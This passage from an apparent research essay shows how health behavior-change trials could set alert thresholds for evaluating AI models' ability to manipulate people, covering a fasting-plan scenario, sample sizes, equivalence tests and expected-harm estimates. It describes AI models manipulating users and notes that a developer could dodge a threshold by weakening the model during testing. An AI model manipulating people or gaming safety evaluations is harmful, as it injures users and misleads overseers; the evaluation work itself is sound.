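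The harm is more likely to be concentrated in a small group. Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot for an average of one hour a day, with a standard deviation of one hour. A new version leaves use unchanged for 990 of them and raises it from one hour to seven for the other 10. Average use rises by only 3.6 minutes a day, a standardized difference of 0.06. This is less than half the effect of standalone exercise programs, even though 10 people now spend much of their waking day with the chatbot.

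### Acts for which the comparison is informative

The argument fails mainly because manipulators sometimes work under more favorable conditions than the trials did. How much this difference matters depends on whether the target has to keep cooperating. A person who is trying to exercise more can change her mind every day, and a manipulator trying to alter such a routine would face the same problem as a health program. The trials are informative about behavior that requires this continued cooperation, especially when the AI contacts a broad population and people understand what they are being asked to do.

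The trial results are also useful for judging attempts to make people stop a medication, if the evaluator includes the benzodiazepine trials as well as the reminder trials. The refill-reminder trials are a rough starting point for judging attempts to change voter turnout.

Health trials are a poor guide to whether a manipulator can get someone to make a single payment, disclose a password or choose one product over a similar one, because each act takes only a moment of cooperation and the manipulator can hide what it really is. Simulated scams and experiments with covert advertising are closer matches. For dependence on a chatbot, the right comparison would be a trial that follows users for months and measures both their average use and how many reach harmful levels.

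## How trial evidence could set an alert threshold

Health trials are most informative about acts that require months of cooperation, so the example below starts with such an act. Some of the example's numbers are invented for illustration.

### A worked example

1. Name the harmful act. A company sells a fasting plan that is dangerous for some people. It uses an AI model to keep customers on the plan for six months, and the customers believe that fasting will make them healthier.
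2. Choose a harmless act of similar cost and duration. Quitting smoking also means resisting a craving many times a day for months in the hope of better health, so the evaluator instructs the model to get volunteers to quit.
3. Select matching trials. The evaluator uses the 13 trials in the 2019 Cochrane review that compared text messages with minimal support. The comparison group in the AI test should receive similar support.
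4. Form the expected range of effects.
5. Set the alert at a stated point in that range before testing the model.

For the fourth step, the evaluator starts from the average risk ratio in those trials, 1.54. If the 13 trials had roughly equal weight, the review's confidence interval and its I² of 71% imply that the true effects had a standard deviation of about 0.40 on the logarithmic scale. The formula for a prediction interval then gives the range for a new program. Suppose a pilot study finds that 10% of similar smokers quit with minimal support:

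| Point in the expected range | Risk ratio | Quit rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.54 | 15% | 5 points |
| 80th percentile | 2.2 | 22% | 12 points |
| 90th percentile | 2.7 | 27% | 17 points |
| Upper end of the 95% prediction interval | 3.9 | 39% | 29 points |

The evaluator sets the alert at the 80th percentile, a gain of 12 points. Measured as a ratio, this effect is about as large as that of the txt2stop program. Roughly one in five ordinary text programs would exceed this threshold, which is tolerable because an alert only leads to a closer look. An alert at the upper end of the range would let a model more than triple the quit rate without triggering a review.

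The alert must also leave room for models to improve before the next test, a margin that Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) calls a "safety buffer". Suppose the evaluator considers a gain of 20 points dangerous and expects models to improve by up to 10 points between tests. The alert would then have to be at 10 points, even though the trials suggest 12.

Choosing a harmless act as a substitute is the weakest step. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose checking such substitutes by measuring how well results on one task predict results on similar ones. They suggest, as an example of a passing mark, that the substitute should explain more than 25% of the variation, though one that barely passed would leave almost three-quarters unexplained. For manipulation, an evaluator could test several models on several harmless acts and see whether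 the models that do best on one also do best on the others.

The six-month wait is a practical problem because Google assesses a new frontier model before its first external release. An evaluator could base the release decision on one-month quit rates and use the six-month results to improve the next threshold. Vaccaro and colleagues also suggest using data from older models to predict a new model's effect from its benchmark scores, and running human trials only as spot checks or when a prediction is worrying.

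### How many people the test needs

For a yes-or-no outcome, the approximate number of people needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. To detect a rise from 10% to 15%, the effect of a typical text program, the study needs 7.84 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or about 680 people per group. If a quarter will drop out, it must enroll about 910 per group.

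Detecting a rise to the alert level of 22% would take only about 140 people per group. But if the model had the same effect as an ordinary program, a study of that size would often be too imprecise to show that the effect was below the alert level.

Published advice on significance levels and power conflicts. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a significance level of 0.005 for new claims about AI, partly because false positives could set bad precedents in a young field. With 680 people per group, a test at that level would have about a 50% chance of detecting the rise to 15%, compared with 80% at the 0.05 level. Vaccaro and colleagues keep the 0.05 level and ask for at least 95% power, because they consider overlooking a dangerous model worse than a false alarm. Their standard would require about 1,130 people per group. It suits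 an alert threshold better, since a false alarm would lead only to an unnecessary review.

Behavior-change trials can help with this planning even if nobody uses them to set a threshold. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests planning for a standardized difference of 0.3 to 0.4 when no benchmark exists. A typical text program has a smaller effect, about 0.26. A study designed to detect a difference of 0.4, with about 250 people per group, would miss an effect that small about 60% of the time.

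People in the comparison group may also use AI on their own. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, warns that participants without assigned AI access may use commercial tools after hours or encounter AI through search engines. Suppose 30% of the comparison group got equally effective help from a chatbot at home. The group's overall quit rate would rise from 10% to 11.5%, and the study would need about 1,470 people per group instead of 680.

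### Why a small study cannot clear a model

Suppose an evaluator tests 100 people per group, and 15 people quit with the AI model and 10 without it. The difference is not statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −4 to 14 percentage points, so the model could have no effect or one above the alert threshold. A study this small would fail to detect a true rise from 10% to 15% about four times in five.

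Studies of whether AI helps people make weapons are often small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a comparison of 15 teams and a trial with 30 experts, neither of which found a significant effect, and a laboratory study with eight people that found no evidence of an effect. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that developers state what size of effect such experiments could and could not detect.

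To clear a model, the evaluator must show that any effect is below the alert threshold. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests, which check whether the effect lies within limits fixed in advance. Only the upper limit matters for an alert, so a simple rule is to review any model whose confidence interval reaches 12 points. With 680 people per group and quit rates of 15% and 10%, the interval runs from about 1.5 to 8.5 points, and the model passes. With 100 per group and the same quit rates, the interval is wide enough to require a review, so running a small study doesn't help a developer avoid one.

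### Adding a proven program

Even a large study can fail to detect influence if the participants are unusually hard to persuade or the researchers measure the outcome badly. Researchers can check for this by adding a third group that receives a program already known to work, such as the txt2stop messages. If the study can't detect that program's effect, it can't rule out an AI effect of the same size. Drug researchers use the same design and call a trial's ability to detect an effective treatment "assay sensitivity".

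Suppose the quit rates are 10% with minimal support, 11% with the proven program and 11% with the AI model. The program usually adds at least 5 points, so something about this study may have weakened its effect, and the same problem could have weakened the model's effect. Without the program's result for comparison, the model would look harmless. If the program had instead raised the quit rate to 16%, the model's 11% would be much more reassuring.

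The third group also lets evaluators compare the model directly with the program, using the same people, comparator and outcome. This avoids most of the adjustments needed to compare a new test with old trials.

The extra group increases the total from about 1,360 people to 2,040. A study with 80% power misses a real effect one time in five, so one failure to detect the program would not prove that the study was insensitive. Using 1,130 people per group would lower that miss rate to one in 20. The method also requires a program proven to change the chosen behavior. Such programs exist for quitting smoking but may not exist for signing a petition about an unfamiliar policy.

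### From an effect to expected harm

To estimate roughly how dangerous an effect is, an evaluator can multiply five quantities:

expected harm = people reached × share who engage × effect × share who persist × harm per person

"Effect" is the risk difference among those who engage. "Persist" means continuing long enough for the harm to occur. If the study measured the effect after six months, the share who persist should cover only the period after those six months. If the harm is a single payment, the share is 1.

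Suppose that one in every 100 people who persist with the fasting plan needs hospital treatment because of it. The table compares a widely used chatbot that has a small effect with a specialized one that has a large effect:

| | Widely used chatbot | Specialized chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 50 million | 100,000 |
| Share who engage | 10% | 20% |
| Effect | 1 point | 15 points |
| Share who persist | 50% | 50% |
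| Hospital admissions per person who persists | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Expected extra admissions | 250 | 15 |

An alert threshold of 12 points would flag only the specialized chatbot, which is 15 times as persuasive as the widely used one, even though the widely used one does almost 17 times as much harm.

The evaluator can also work backward from a tolerable amount of harm. If a company would accept at most 100 extra admissions, the widely used chatbot's effect would have to stay below 0.4 percentage points. Detecting a rise from 10% to 10.4% would take about 90,000 people per group, so the company could hardly enforce that limit with a pre-release experiment. It would have to rely on monitoring after release, or on limits to what the chatbot does and whom it reaches.

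These estimates are very uncertain. If each of the five inputs could be twice or half its assumed value, the result could be up to 32 times too high or too low. The calculation is still useful for seeing which input matters most and whether a threshold is in the right range.

Google already considers the scale of a release, but mainly when judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable after a model has reached a critical level. It notes that small, private releases may be much less risky than public ones. Google DeepMind also reports that its updated methods assess additional expected harm more directly, instead of focusing mainly on capability. But for manipulation, it has not published an estimate linking an effect on participants to an amount of harm.

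### Other yardsticks

Developers and researchers already judge manipulation in several other ways:

| Yardstick | Question it helps answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided reading material | How much does conversation add to reading? | The result depends on how persuasive the material is |
| An earlier model | Is influence growing? | Small increases add up, and the earlier model may not have been safe |
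| Human persuaders | Does AI outperform people whom a manipulator could hire? | Ignores how cheaply AI can reach more people |
| Count of manipulative tactics | How often does the model try to manipulate? | Did not predict what people did in the Gemini studies |
| Behavior-change trials | Is the effect on lasting behavior unusual? | The acts, people and methods differ |

Comparing each model only with the previous one can miss a gradual increase. If every new model influences 2 more people in 100 than the last, no single comparison is likely to show a significant difference, but after ten releases the increase is 20 percentage points. In February 2026, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro was below the alert threshold, with a maximum odds ratio of 3.6 for belief change compared with non-AI material, the same as Gemini 3 Pro. If the threshold applies to that measure, it must be higher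 than 3.6. An odds ratio of 3.6 would raise the share of people who change their beliefs from 50% to 78%. Outsiders can infer little from this about the threshold for actions.

Some developers test persuasion without human participants. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes a game in which Grok 4.20 tried to trick a smaller model, Grok 3 Mini, into saying a codeword within 15 turns. Grok 4.20 won 8% of the games, compared with 13% for Grok 4, and xAI concluded that the model's persuasive abilities did not pose a significant risk. The game is cheap to run and repeat, but a model's failure to trick another model is weak evidence about how it would do with people.

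Tests of opinion change can have the opposite problem, where nearly every model scores close to the maximum. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) put most of the models it tested in a "yellow zone" for persuasion, which calls for stronger safeguards and controlled release. In a 2026 edition, six newer models succeeded in 82% to 99% of attempts to reverse an attitude. When ordinary models score this high, the success rate can't reveal an unusually persuasive one.

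Vaccaro and colleagues propose measuring how much AI helps people carry out harmful tasks by dividing their performance with AI by their performance without it. They give a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that should cause concern. This threshold would be very lenient for manipulation. In the smoking example, the quit rate would have to rise from 10% to 50% to reach it. If more than 20% of people would perform an act anyway, no model could reach it, because the rate can't exceed 100%.

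Evaluators can't answer all the questions with any one yardstick in the table. An evaluator with a limited budget should probably use both reading material, which makes a cheap comparison group, and a proven program where one exists.

### The case against a threshold

Some researchers reject statistical thresholds for studies of dangerous AI assistance. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten people with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five who had access to ChatGPT succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. After a second attempt, four people in the ChatGPT group and three in the internet group had succeeded.

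Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that formal hypothesis tests make no sense for such studies because people differ too much and success is too hard to measure. They would rather record in detail where participants succeed or get stuck, and how they use the AI. Their objection is strongest for laboratory work, where every participant needs days of supervision, but an online study of persuasion can recruit thousands of people and count a simple outcome. Detailed records could still help show whether smokers quit because the model helped them plan or because it frightened them with false claims.

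A numeric threshold can also miss severe harm to a few people when the average effect is small. A developer that knows the threshold could stay below it by giving the model weaker instructions during the test. A threshold based on effects also doesn't count failed attempts to manipulate people.

But a company without a threshold still has to decide whether to release the model, and it can choose its standard after seeing the results. The objections are better reasons to limit how the threshold is used than to go without one. An effect above the threshold should always trigger a review, but a model should not be cleared just because its effect falls below it.

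### Ethical limits on testing

An evaluator can't have a model put volunteers on a dangerous fast to measure how many are hospitalized. Akbulut and colleagues therefore kept the stakes low, and an ethics committee chaired by independent academics supervised their studies. Afterward, participants watched a video and read an explanation of the study, then took a mandatory quiz to check their understanding.

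A study with a harmless goal can still raise ethical problems. In the smoking example, the comparison group would receive less help than researchers know how to give, so the evaluator should offer those smokers a proven program once the study ends. Instructing the model to deceive people into quitting would also wrong them by the standards of Akbulut and colleagues, even if their health improved. Warning participants about the deception would make the study more honest but could change the effect being measured. An ethics committee would have to decide whether a full explanation afterward was enough.

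Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend that laboratory tests stay safe even when participants make mistakes. A persuasion test also has to be safe if the model persuades too well. Someone talked into a supplement trial might keep taking similar products, and a debriefing may not undo a belief built up over weeks of conversation. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises researchers to list possible harms in advance, record them in every group, and treat unequal dropout as a warning sign.

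The hardest limit is that researchers have good reason to exclude vulnerable people, such as those with dementia, severe loneliness or a history of fraud losses, from experiments on manipulation. Manipulators may seek out these same people, so tests on healthy volunteers will tend to underestimate the effect on likely victims, however large the sample. Evaluators can lower the alert threshold to compensate, but they will have to estimate the size of the gap from surveys of victims and from incidents after release.
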